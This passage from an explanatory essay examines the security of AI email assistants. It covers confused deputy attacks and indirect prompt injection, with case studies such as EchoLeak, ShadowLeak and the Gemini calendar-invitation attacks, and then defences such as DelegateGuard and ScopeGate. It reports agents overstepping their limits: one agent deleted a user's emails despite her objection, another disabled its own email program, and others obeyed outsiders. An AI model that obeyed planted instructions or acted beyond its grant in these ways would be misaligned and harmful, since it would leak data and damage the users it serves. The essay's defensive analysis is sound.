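The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong action doesn't make another more likely. This is doubtful for an agent, because an assistant that misreads one Italian date will probably misread the others, and one that has lost an instruction may violate it at every step. Suppose instead that the 800 actions came in 80 batches of ten, and that each batch had a 0.5% chance of being entirely wrong. Dana would still average four wrong actions a month, but her chance of having any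 in a given month would fall to about 33%. She would have more months without errors, but any month with errors would have at least ten.

### Comparison with human error

Dana could have misread 03/04 herself, and people also send emails to the wrong address. Britain's data protection regulator has long listed misaddressed emails among the most common breaches that organisations report to it. But these reports don't include how many emails people sent correctly, so we can't use them to calculate an error rate to compare with an agent's.

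Neither WorkBench nor ClawsBench includes a human baseline. Styles and colleagues point out that people would do the tasks by clicking through ordinary programs, so their results would partly reflect how good those programs are. It is therefore quite possible that the best agents already make fewer mistakes per task than a busy purchasing manager.

Even then, an agent's worst mistakes could differ from a person's. A human assistant who misunderstood Yue would have had to work through her inbox by hand, and would almost certainly have stopped when she said "Do not do that". OpenClaw had cleared out hundreds of emails by the time she ended its processes.

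## What happens when an outsider's message steers the agent?

The hinge supplier's email was honest, but Dana's assistant misread it. A sender can also write an email that gets the assistant to do something Dana never asked for, such as forwarding her customer list. The assistant then becomes a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone not entitled to it.

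### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also collected usage statistics for Tymshare, which had given it permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could save them.

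A compiler at Tymshare had a licence to write files in the directory that held the company's billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for the compiler's debugging information. The customer had no right to change the bills, but the operating system let the compiler overwrite them because the compiler had a licence for that directory.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep the two apart. It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging file and Tymshare's only for the statistics. Hardy also points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. An AI assistant can become unsafe in the same way. If the maker of an assistant that only wrote summaries adds a tool for sending mail, a planted instruction that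 was once a nuisance can cause a leak, even though the model is the same.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have chosen the billing file because they had no capability for it. Some newer agent designs build on this idea.

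### Whose rights are missing?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for a confused deputy attack:

*(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R*

R is the set of permitted pairs, so the condition holds when the agent is allowed to access a resource that the requesting user is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up using its own administrative access. Similarly, the junior analyst learned the chief executive's pay in a Slack channel because the agent answered using the finance officer's access.

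Dana's inbox doesn't meet this condition. Her assistant works with her access, so she is allowed to open everything it can open. The sender of the incoming email has no such rights, but never signed in to the assistant or to Gmail, so neither received a request from the sender that it could reject.

Siu and colleagues cover this case under *indirect prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions placed in content it reads. Their definition requires that the instruction came from a source the system has not authenticated and that the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Without the second condition, many ordinary business requests would count as attacks. For example, if the hinge supplier asks Dana to quote the order number in her reply, she wants the assistant to do it.

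| Case | Who lacks the right? | Confused deputy in Hardy's broad sense | Confused deputy as Siu and colleagues define it | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer has the compiler overwrite the bills | The customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| An analyst asks an agent about pay | The analyst | Yes | Yes | No |
| An outsider's email makes Dana's assistant forward her customer list | The sender | Yes | No | Yes |
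| The assistant misreads 03/04 | Nobody | No | No | No |

The definition of injection works less well when the outsider's instruction fits the task. Suppose Dana asks an agent to pay the hinge supplier's latest invoice, and a fraudulent email gives a new bank account. Paying the invoice serves her task, but a stranger has decided where the money goes. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which text on a recipe website specifies which payment card a shopping agent should use. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. Yet their formula for a secure action allows instructions from any source if the action serves the task, so the purchase would qualify as secure. Their judgment of the example seems right and the formula too lenient. The test for a bank account should be whether the sender was entitled to choose it.

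### Who can reach the agent?

A model receives Dana's request and the emails together, as one long text. Software can mark which parts come from outside, and developers train models to give the user's instructions priority. These measures reduce the chance that the model will follow a planted instruction, but don't eliminate it.

An attacker usually needs only Dana's email address to get text in front of the model, and that address is on every purchase order she sends. Mail authentication doesn't prevent this, because a message from the attacker's own domain can pass every check. If Dana has set up a task that runs whenever a new message arrives, the attacker also decides when the assistant reads it.

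Attackers can hide the instructions from Dana in parts of an email's code that mail programs don't display, in invisible text, or in zero-width characters. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, notes that the model may never receive such text, depending on how the product extracts an email's contents. An assistant's maker can therefore remove much of it. Removing hidden text doesn't stop visible instructions, though, and an attacker has little reason to hide instructions if the assistant reads the email before Dana does.

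### Where the read-only limit disappears

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, treat injection as a way around authorisation. Their worked example starts with a harmless request:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading.
2. The agent opens a message that contains an outsider's text.
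3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the limit to reading.
5. A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The service that makes the change can verify who called it, but not that a stranger's email caused the call.

The read-only limit was only implied by the word "summarise", and it is lost at step 4. The finance agent has its own access and cannot tell from the request whether the user wanted this payment. If the finance agent had needed to present a credential containing the limit, the tool would have refused the payment at step 5.

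Even without a second agent, Dana's assistant could send an email when she asked only for a summary. She has granted it gmail.modify, which covers both reading and sending, so Gmail would accept a call to send_message during the summary task. Only the model's interpretation of her request, and any check in the assistant's software, could prevent the call.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that the severity of an injection depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how sophisticated the planted text is. This is true of the worst possible outcome, but an agent with little authority can still do harm if the attacker is ingenious enough, as researchers found with Microsoft's assistant.

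### Stealing data without permission to send

Microsoft 365 Copilot could read an employee's mail and files in early 2025, but it couldn't send email. Researchers at Aim Security still found a way to make it leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study named after the flaw, reconstructs the attack.

The attacker sent an employee an email phrased as a normal business request to a person, which got it past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot included in its answer an image whose web address contained confidential details from the documents. The employee's program loaded the image automatically. The image request went through a Microsoft service that the program's security rules allowed, so the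 details reached the attacker's server.

The employee would have noticed at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything, although they do have to use Copilot.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation, but it classed the attack as one that criminals could automate, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

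Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind, though it was a demonstration attack on a real product. It proves that one sequence of steps got through several layers of protection at a large company, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. If a user had connected the feature to Gmail, a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used ShadowLeak against a victim either.

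As these two cases show, an agent with read-only access to a mail account can still send information out if it can also load a web page or an image. If Dana had granted only gmail.readonly, Google would have refused to send an email for the assistant, but a visit to the attacker's website would not have gone through Google.

### From an invitation to the bedroom window

An attacker can also steer an agent through the calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), researchers attacked Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They put the instructions for many of the attacks in the title of a calendar invitation. These attacks began when the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up.

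The researchers describe 14 attack scenarios. In one, Gemini deleted a calendar event. In others, it opened an apartment's windows, switched on a boiler or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. Google had designed Gemini so that the part that reads the calendar could not directly start the part that controls the home. But the calendar part passed the invitation's title to the central model, which could start both, and the central model started the home part after the user's next ordinary reply.

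Nassi and colleagues classify 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. This is not a success rate. They gave each threat a score for its impact and another for its likelihood, which is an average of six ratings from 0 to 3. For nearly all of the attacks, the likelihood works out like this:

*(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5*

The ratings mean that an attacker needs ordinary equipment, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's address and less than a day of preparation, can attack at any time, and relies on the user doing something common. A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score therefore measures how easy an attack is to attempt. It doesn't account for how often Gemini ignored the planted text or how many criminals were trying.

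The impact scores are also debatable. The researchers rate a deleted meeting as minor because the user can easily schedule it again. That seems fair for a dentist's appointment, but not for Dana's delivery meeting, which has twelve attendees and a booked room.

A Google setting controls whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar. Users can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. Nassi and colleagues suspect most people keep the default. The stricter settings would help protect Dana from strangers, but "known senders" still allows invitations from anyone she has dealt with before, including a supplier whose account a criminal has taken over.

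The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted instructions. The researchers estimate that measures like these could lower the risks to between very low and medium. In its statement, Google called the attack techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

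### When the agent takes orders from the wrong person

Some agents follow requests from people who aren't their owners, so an outsider doesn't always need hidden text to steer them. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, and had extensive control of their own virtual computers.

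The study describes eleven cases that went wrong. Agents followed instructions from people with no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people impersonating their owners. In a dispute over confidentiality, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program instead. The study also reports failed attempts, including an injection broadcast to several agents and a request for help with forging email.

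Each agent had its own ProtonMail account rather than access to a person's mailbox, so the study doesn't measure what an outsider could do with the kind of access Dana granted. The researchers were also looking for failures and don't report how many attempts each one took, but one clear case is enough to show that a weakness exists. This weakness probably matters more in Dana's mailbox, where the agent could give away her contacts and years of correspondence.

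An outsider who steers Dana's assistant could also exploit her contacts' trust in her. Suppose a planted email gets the assistant to write to her suppliers. The messages come from her real address and pass authentication, and if the suppliers have assistants, those assistants will read the messages too. Surapani and colleagues cite a demonstration of "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. An attacker could therefore use one badly defended mailbox to reach people who would never open a stranger's email.

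Deleting the original message may not end the attack, because many assistants keep notes about their user between sessions, and a planted instruction can get into those notes. Dana would then have to check the assistant's memory as well as her inbox. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were more vulnerable to instructions in their memory than to direct ones, because the agents treated stored text as established fact.

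### Phishing that works through the summary

Criminals have begun to write emails aimed at AI assistants. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, reported malicious instructions hidden in harmless-looking emails. In October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign in which the same email targeted both the recipient and the assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal mail and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If the reader ignored it, hidden text could prompt the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent.

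Another email contained an invoice and hidden text that told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. The attack works even if the assistant has no permission to send mail or move money, because an employee who believes the summary will make the change.

In the earlier cases, a supplier believed the assistant because its message came from Dana. In this fraud, a criminal would inherit Dana's trust in her assistant. The software developer Apollo Raines told Arntz that people "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". Dana might well ignore a strange invoice in her inbox but act on the same request in her morning list of tasks.

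The reports show that attackers are trying this, but not that it works. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither article identifies an assistant that obeyed or a company that lost money. Arntz's article, published by the security company Malwarebytes, mostly relays Barracuda's findings, so the two articles are effectively one piece of evidence. Barracuda also sells protection against such emails. Still, its main advice, that a person should approve every payment and every change to a supplier's bank details, is sensible and doesn't require buying anything.

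### What a low success rate means

Developers can fairly reply that models now resist most planted instructions. Companies have trained models for this since the first attacks, and the flaws in Copilot, Deep Research and Gemini were closed or reduced in 2025. But a sender who fails can try again, and small chances add up over many tries, as they do with the assistant's own mistakes. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

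| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These rates are invented, but they cover the range in which a developer might call a model resistant. An email costs almost nothing to send, and the attacker can target other people besides Dana. At a success rate of 0.1%, sending one message to each of 10,000 users of the same assistant would work about ten times.

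An assistant that ignores an attacker's message once will probably ignore an identical copy, so repeated attempts are not really independent, and the attacker has to vary the text. Repetition can also help defenders, because a company that runs an assistant for millions of people can spot a suspicious message in one account and block it in the others.

The table leaves out a bigger advantage for the attacker, the chance to practice. Anyone can subscribe to the assistant Dana uses, connect it to their own mailbox and send messages there until one works. Nassi and colleagues developed their invitations on their own accounts, without inside access to Gemini. The first email Dana receives may therefore be far more likely to work than the average attempt in a developer's tests. It could still fail, because her mailbox and settings differ from the attacker's and the maker may have since updated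 the model. The main difference between an attack and an error the assistant makes by chance, such as misreading a date, is that the attacker searches for a sentence the model gets wrong.

Published percentages are hard to apply to a real mailbox because they depend on which attacks the testers used and whether they adapted those attacks after each failure. Some figures, such as the rates of unsafe actions in ClawsBench, also include problems other than injection. Surapani and colleagues add that no standard benchmark weights successful attacks by the harm the agent could do. A model that follows 1% of planted instructions poses a small risk if it can only label mail, but a serious one if it can pay invoices.

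They argue that a remaining rate of a few per cent may be tolerable when it affects the quality of a text, but not when it affects irreversible actions. That seems right for Dana. She could live with an assistant that occasionally puts a fraudulent email at the top of her summary, as long as she checks before acting on it. But if it is allowed to write to her suppliers while she is in a meeting, one successful attack is enough to send a message she hasn't checked.

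## Can the agent be given less access than the user has?

To answer the hinge supplier, Dana's assistant only had to read one email thread and reply to it. Its token also let it read years of other mail, write to anyone and move messages to the trash. In principle, Dana could have given it far less access. Under an old rule in computer security, whoever passes on a permission may narrow it but never widen it.

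Engineers call this narrowing *attenuation*. Suppose Dana gives her assistant a grant G₀, the assistant passes a grant G₁ to a second agent, and the second agent passes G₂ to a third. The rule requires:

*G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. However long the chain becomes, each agent in it can do only what Dana allowed at the start, and an attacker who takes over the third agent gets at most G₂.

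### A grant for one task

Dana is about to go into a meeting and wants the assistant to settle the hinge delivery while she is away. A grant cut to the size of that task might look like this:

| | The assistant's access with gmail.modify | A grant for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Mail it can read | The whole mailbox | The thread "Hinge delivery 03/04" |
| What it can do | Read, draft, send, label, move to the trash | Read and reply |
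| Whom it can write to | Anyone | The supplier's orders address and Dana's warehouse manager |
| How long it lasts | Until Dana revokes it or it lapses | One hour |

If a planted email told the assistant to forward her customer list, the assistant could neither open the list nor email the attacker. It also couldn't empty her inbox as Summer Yue's agent did, or create a filter that hides a supplier's mail. Someone who stole the credential that evening couldn't use it to get anything.

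If the assistant needed help with the supplier's Italian, it could give a translation agent permission to read the thread and return text to the assistant for the rest of the hour. It couldn't let the translation agent write to the haulier, because the assistant doesn't have permission to do that itself.

Gmail's scopes can't express a grant this narrow, so something else has to hold it and check each action against it.

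### How DelegateGuard checks an action

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026, *DelegateGuard*) built a program that gives an agent less access than its user has. The program is a *reference monitor*, which every action the agent proposes has to pass through. It contains no language model that a planted instruction could manipulate.

Each grant in DelegateGuard has seven parts. Here they are with Dana's task filled in:

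| Part | What it records | Dana's task |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Which agent may use the grant | Her assistant |
| Purpose | What the work is for | Settling the hinge delivery |
| Data labels | Which kinds of data the agent may move | The hinge thread |
| Operations | What it may do | Read, reply, delegate |
| Destinations | Where data may go | The two addresses, and the translation agent |
| Delegation depth | How many further times agents may pass the grant on | 1 |
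| Revocation mark | Whether someone has cancelled it | No |

The prototype has no expiry time, though the researchers note that a real deployment could add one. Dana's one-hour limit would need that addition.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if every one of these conditions holds:

*allowed = correct holder ∧ purpose within the grant ∧ operation granted ∧ all data labels granted ∧ destination granted ∧ nothing in the chain revoked*

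The symbol ∧ means "and", so the monitor refuses if any condition fails. It applies a similar test when one agent passes work to another. The new grant's purpose, labels, operations and destinations must all lie within the old grant's, and its depth must be smaller.

The researchers illustrate this with a user who wants a summary of a confidential contract:

1. A trusted component, the *adapter*, turns the user's request into the first grant, which the researchers call the root grant. It lets a coordinating agent read, transform and transmit the contract's confidential clauses, but only to the user and to internal destinations.
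2. The coordinating agent gives the formatting to a worker agent, with a narrower grant. The worker may transform text and transmit it to the user.
3. A sentence planted in the contract tells the worker to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside web address.
4. The worker's model falls for it and proposes the transmission.
5. The monitor finds that the address isn't among the worker's destinations. It refuses and logs the reason.

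If the worker tried to create a helper that could reach the outside address, the monitor would refuse that too. If the user cancelled the job, the monitor would revoke the root grant and everything descended from it. Revocation matters because agent software often queues tasks, and a worker may start one after the user has cancelled the whole job.

### Tests of DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong and colleagues built five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. They combined each with three places to plant an instruction and three kinds of violation, which gave 45 attacks. The monitor blocked every attack and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions.

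That result is weaker than it sounds, because every attack asked for something outside the grant and any correctly written monitor would have blocked it. The researchers describe the test as a check that the program matches its specification. They also ran the monitor over 517,401 real emails from the Enron archive without an error, but the monitor reads only labels, not the text, so this run tested only whether it could handle the volume.

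The tests with language models better show why such a monitor is worth having. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 attacks, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. DelegateGuard stopped all of these. In one email attack, Qwen received the refusal and had a chance to revise its plan, but it proposed the same forbidden transmission again. Current commercial models would resist many more of the attacks, but the monitor's refusals don't depend on the model's resistance.

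The researchers then compared five ways of handling complete workflows, in 450 runs with scripted agents:

| Treatment | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which labelled data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks messages containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

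On leaks alone, DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list of allowed destinations. But it also blocked ten other cases that the list allowed. In five of them, an agent kept working after the user had cancelled the job, and in the other five, an agent sent a permitted destination data that it had no right to move.

The same 20% leak rate appeared in a separate set of 90 runs in which Qwen agents held conversations with one another. With DelegateGuard monitoring them, 9 of the 45 attacked runs leaked, compared with 38 without the monitor. All 9 leaks were in code review, where every attacked run leaked, while the other four workflows had no leaks.

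In the code review workflow, the legitimate destination was a comment that outsiders could read, so an agent allowed to post there could also post the secret. In a further test on workflows with such destinations, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded, compared with none when the researchers treated all the destinations as internal.

This is a problem for Dana because her assistant's most useful work is writing to suppliers, who are outsiders. The email workflow in the tests was easier to protect because its agents reported only to the user.

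### Who writes the grant?

DelegateGuard enforces whatever root grant it receives. To test how much depends on that grant, the researchers introduced mistakes into the adapter while leaving the monitor unchanged. When they added one outside web address "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on grants the user had already revoked. When the grant instead lacked permission to transmit, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions.

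Dana would run into both problems. If the assistant had to ask the haulier something before answering the supplier, it would be stuck until she came out of her meeting. After a few mornings like that, she might well allow it to write to anyone.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) explains why it is dangerous, though convenient, to let the assistant's model work out the grant from her request. If a planted email can influence which action the model proposes, it can also influence which permissions the model requests. Mellafe Zuvic therefore insists that no part of the policy come from a model's output at any stage, even when someone prepares the policy in advance.

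This strict rule is easier to follow in email than it sounds, because a thread already has a list of participants. The assistant's ordinary software could give Dana an "answer this thread" button and fill in the addresses without using the model. That wouldn't help if the attacker started the thread, because the attacker would then be a participant. DelegateGuard proposes that the user or an organisational rule confirm any new outside destination, which covers that case if Dana checks the address carefully.

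Labels are another difficulty. In the researchers' design, the connector that fetches a message labels it, for example as part of a private thread. But if the assistant has read both the hinge thread and a rival supplier's price list, its reply could draw on either, and the prototype assumes that labels survive when the model rewrites the text. An agent in the prototype also declares which labels its own action carries, so a compromised agent can leave them out. The safest version of Dana's grant would prevent the model from reading the price list at all.

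### What agent frameworks check

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the right software. A framework would be a natural place for these checks, but two studies from 2026 found almost none there.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All four let a developer choose which tools the model may use. By default, none of them checks whether the details of a call are permitted before carrying it out. In Dana's case, such a framework would check that the assistant has a tool called send_message and that the recipient's address is in the right format, but not whether she wants it to write to that person.

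In a demonstration by Mellafe Zuvic, a simulated model issued a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal procedure made the change on a mock payment system. With a program called ScopeGate in between, the same request failed because the account wasn't on a list the merchant had approved.

ScopeGate puts each call through these checks in order:

1. Is the tool covered by the policy?
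2. Are restricted details, such as an account number, on the approved list?
3. For payments, is the amount a real number within the limit?
4. If the action must not happen twice, does the call carry a key that identifies repeats?

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorised calls by an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals and try again. An earlier prototype accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number") because the comparison with the payment limit didn't catch it. A developer can find and permanently fix a flaw like this in a simple check, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's susceptibility to planted text.

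The paper also reports that when an attacker presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. A company that handles large volumes of email has a reason to use cheaper models, so it may need external checks the most.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, require that an agent never exceed the authority it was given, even if an attacker fully controls the model. They tested LangGraph by running it, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation specification. By default, the three frameworks met none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing authority at each step, short-lived credentials and authorisation decisions made outside the model. MCP partly met some of them. Its tokens work only with the server they were issued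 for, but it does not narrow a grant when one agent passes work to another.

As Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and they leave authorisation to the developer, so these findings don't mean that the frameworks are broken. The makers of the best-known assistants may well have added authorisation themselves, but the studies show that a small company that builds an email assistant with default settings probably hasn't.

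Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that narrows each grant and ties it to the identity of the program using it. In 2,000 simulated cases, an agent controlled by an attacker could take an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. This difference largely reflects the environment and task sizes the researchers chose. The simulation is more useful for showing that the damage under the broker stays the same as the company grows.

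Tying a token to a program would have helped against thieves like those who took Drift's tokens, since a token copied to another computer would stop working. But in the researchers' tests, an attacker who could also present the program's identity could still use the token. The Drift attackers had got into the company's cloud environment, so they might have been able to present that identity too.

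Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, which they define as attacks where the agent is authorised but the use is not intended, holds only in some cases. A broker that checks only authority can stop an attacker who wants something outside the task, but not one who wants the agent to send a misleading reply to a supplier it is allowed to contact.

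### Reusing the rules a company already has

Companies have usually already decided who may open which documents and calendars, and repeating this for agents would be tedious. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes adding agents to the existing rules as an extra layer.

Their method suits systems that store permissions as relationships, such as "Dana is an editor of the delivery calendar". Google's internal permission system, Zanzibar, works this way, and the researchers, who are at Huawei, used an open-source counterpart called OpenFGA. They add the agent as a party of its own, a delegation from Dana to the agent, and a scope that limits which resources the delegation covers. The combined rule comes down to this:

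*agent may act = Dana may act ∧ her delegation is valid ∧ the resource is in its scope*

The first term is the company's existing rule, unchanged, so if the warehouse takes away Dana's right to edit its calendar, the assistant loses that right at the same moment. The delegation can also carry conditions that the system checks on each request. For instance, an employee could let an email agent read her mailbox only from inside the company's network. An OAuth token can't adapt like this, because its contents are fixed when the service issues it.

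Limiting resources is also practical because a company can fairly easily write a rule like "allow agent to edit proposals but not budgets", whereas nobody can list everything an agent might do.

An overlay also inherits the mistakes in the existing rules. If Dana can open the salary folder because someone shared it too widely years ago, the first term of the formula is true for that folder, and only a well-chosen scope keeps the agent out. An overlay is also less helpful for outgoing email, because the company's rules cover its own files and staff, not what a supplier in Italy should receive.

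### Narrower access in Google's and Microsoft's products

Google introduced a version of this in August 2026 for the flows that employees build in Workspace Studio. A new flow still runs under its owner's identity, but Google gives it only the privileges it needs. If Dana built a flow that reads delivery confirmations and updates the calendar, it would presumably have no access to her files in Google Drive.

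Each of these flows also has its own identifier in the audit log. If one causes problems, an administrator can suspend particular scopes for it, such as access to Drive, or suspend all flows at once. This applies only to newly created flows, as do the attribution labels.

Google can do this because someone sets a flow's steps before it runs, so software can work out which permissions they require. An open-ended assistant chooses its steps as it goes, so when Dana connects it, nobody knows whether it will need the calendar later that day. That is probably why flows got least privilege sooner than assistants did.

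Microsoft puts a check earlier in the process by requiring an administrator's consent for some delegated permissions, such as reading the full profile of everyone in the company. This prevents some careless grants by employees, but it doesn't narrow a permission once the administrator agrees to it. It also doesn't cover every important email permission, since Mail.ReadWrite.Shared doesn't require an administrator's consent.

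### Google's rule for agents from February 2027

On 24 November 2026, Google announced that from 1 February 2027, AI agents must reach Gmail, Calendar and the other Workspace services through interfaces that Google runs. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes two of them: its MCP servers, for agents that work in the cloud, and a command-line tool, for agents that work in a developer's terminal.

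The obligation is in a new addendum to Google's terms for developers. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the central sentence, which requires "a Google MCP" for any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent". Developers must declare whether their application is an agent, and they may not disguise one. If they break either rule, Google can restrict the tool's access or suspend the account. Ordinary programs, such as a nightly backup, can continue as before.

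The addendum also lets an assistant's maker process Workspace data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks" and requires the maker to delete it when the user disconnects. Google can also set a 30-day limit on keeping memory indexes and user profiles built from the data. When Claire Vo disconnected Instinct, OAuth gave her no way to make the company delete its copies of her email. Under these terms, the company would have a duty to Google to delete them. But that duty is only contractual, and Dana couldn't check whether the maker had met it.

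Google's security argument is that its servers include user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls, so each developer doesn't have to build them. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026), by two Google executives, presents the servers and a new Agent Gateway as a single set of controls for companies. When Google announced usage limits in May, it had also cited the danger of agents moving large amounts of data out by mistake.

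This argument has some merit, because a server between the agent and the mailbox allows every call to be checked outside the model, which the frameworks mostly lack. If Google wanted to offer grants limited to one thread and two recipients, the server would be the obvious place to enforce them. But the features Google has listed are confirmations, logs and settings, and requiring agents to go through the server doesn't by itself reduce what they can do in the mailbox.

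According to Smith, however, Google's older programming interface will keep working for agents, though with lower usage limits and in breach of Google's terms. A thief with a stolen token could therefore bypass the MCP server, and the terms are unlikely to deter them. The rule also doesn't seem to cover an agent that operates Gmail through Dana's browser, because the addendum is part of the terms for the programming interfaces.

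### The objections

Google announced the change two days before Thanksgiving. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from developers and business customers, who complained that it could make agents harder to build. *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail* (Fraga, 2026), from a Brazilian site that follows Google, lists costs, restrictions and security among the criticisms.

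The sharpest early complaint was about sending mail. On 26 November, Smith found that Google's public Gmail server could search mail and create drafts but not send, reply or forward. Google's page on usage quotas said those tools "require partner access and aren't generally available". Anthropic's connector for Claude already offered all three. So even if Dana granted both the same scopes, a large company's assistant could send her email while a small competitor's could only create drafts.

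A day later, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Google's documentation now included sending, replying and forwarding, along with four other mailbox tools. Kowalski discusses them together with the free quota for ordinary projects, which suggests that developers no longer have to be partners to use them. The headline claim that the Gmail server "can't send email" is therefore out of date. Still, this shows how much a small developer now depends on what Google decides to include.

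Gmail's scopes don't let Dana give an agent access to drafts alone. For a few days, the public server did provide that restriction, at least for agents that used only that server. It would have suited some users, although developers saw it as a defect. But Google had made the choice for everybody, and it would be better if Dana or her administrator could make it.

Google says agents that look up the list of tools each time they run will benefit automatically from its improvements. They could also gain new powers this way. An assistant that could only write drafts on Thursday might have a sending tool on Friday, under a scope Dana granted months earlier. A careful developer would set the list of tools in advance and review any additions.

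The change also brings charges for large users, who will pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests from 1 April, according to Parekh (2026) in *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*. Lane (2026), who received the notice Google emailed to everyone with an active Workspace developer project, describes the change in *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP* as putting a price on scale. If Dana's assistant made 200 requests on each of 20 working days a month, an invented figure, its requests would cost between $0.40 and $2 a month at these rates. A company could absorb this for a paying customer, but one running a free assistant with a million such users would owe at least $400,000 a month.

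Parekh regards the rule as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid, and points out that Google's own Gemini already has access. Google does have a commercial interest in making rival assistants depend on it. That doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it is a reason to judge the rule by the controls it gives users, which so far are modest.

### The permitted email that is still wrong

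Suppose all of this worked perfectly. Dana has the grant for one thread, two recipients and one hour, and a monitor like DelegateGuard enforces it without a flaw. The assistant reads 03/04 as 4 March and proposes its confirmation. The monitor goes through its conditions:

| Condition | The confirmation of 4 March | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Dana's assistant | Pass |
| Purpose | Settling the hinge delivery | Pass |
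| Data | Text from the hinge thread | Pass |
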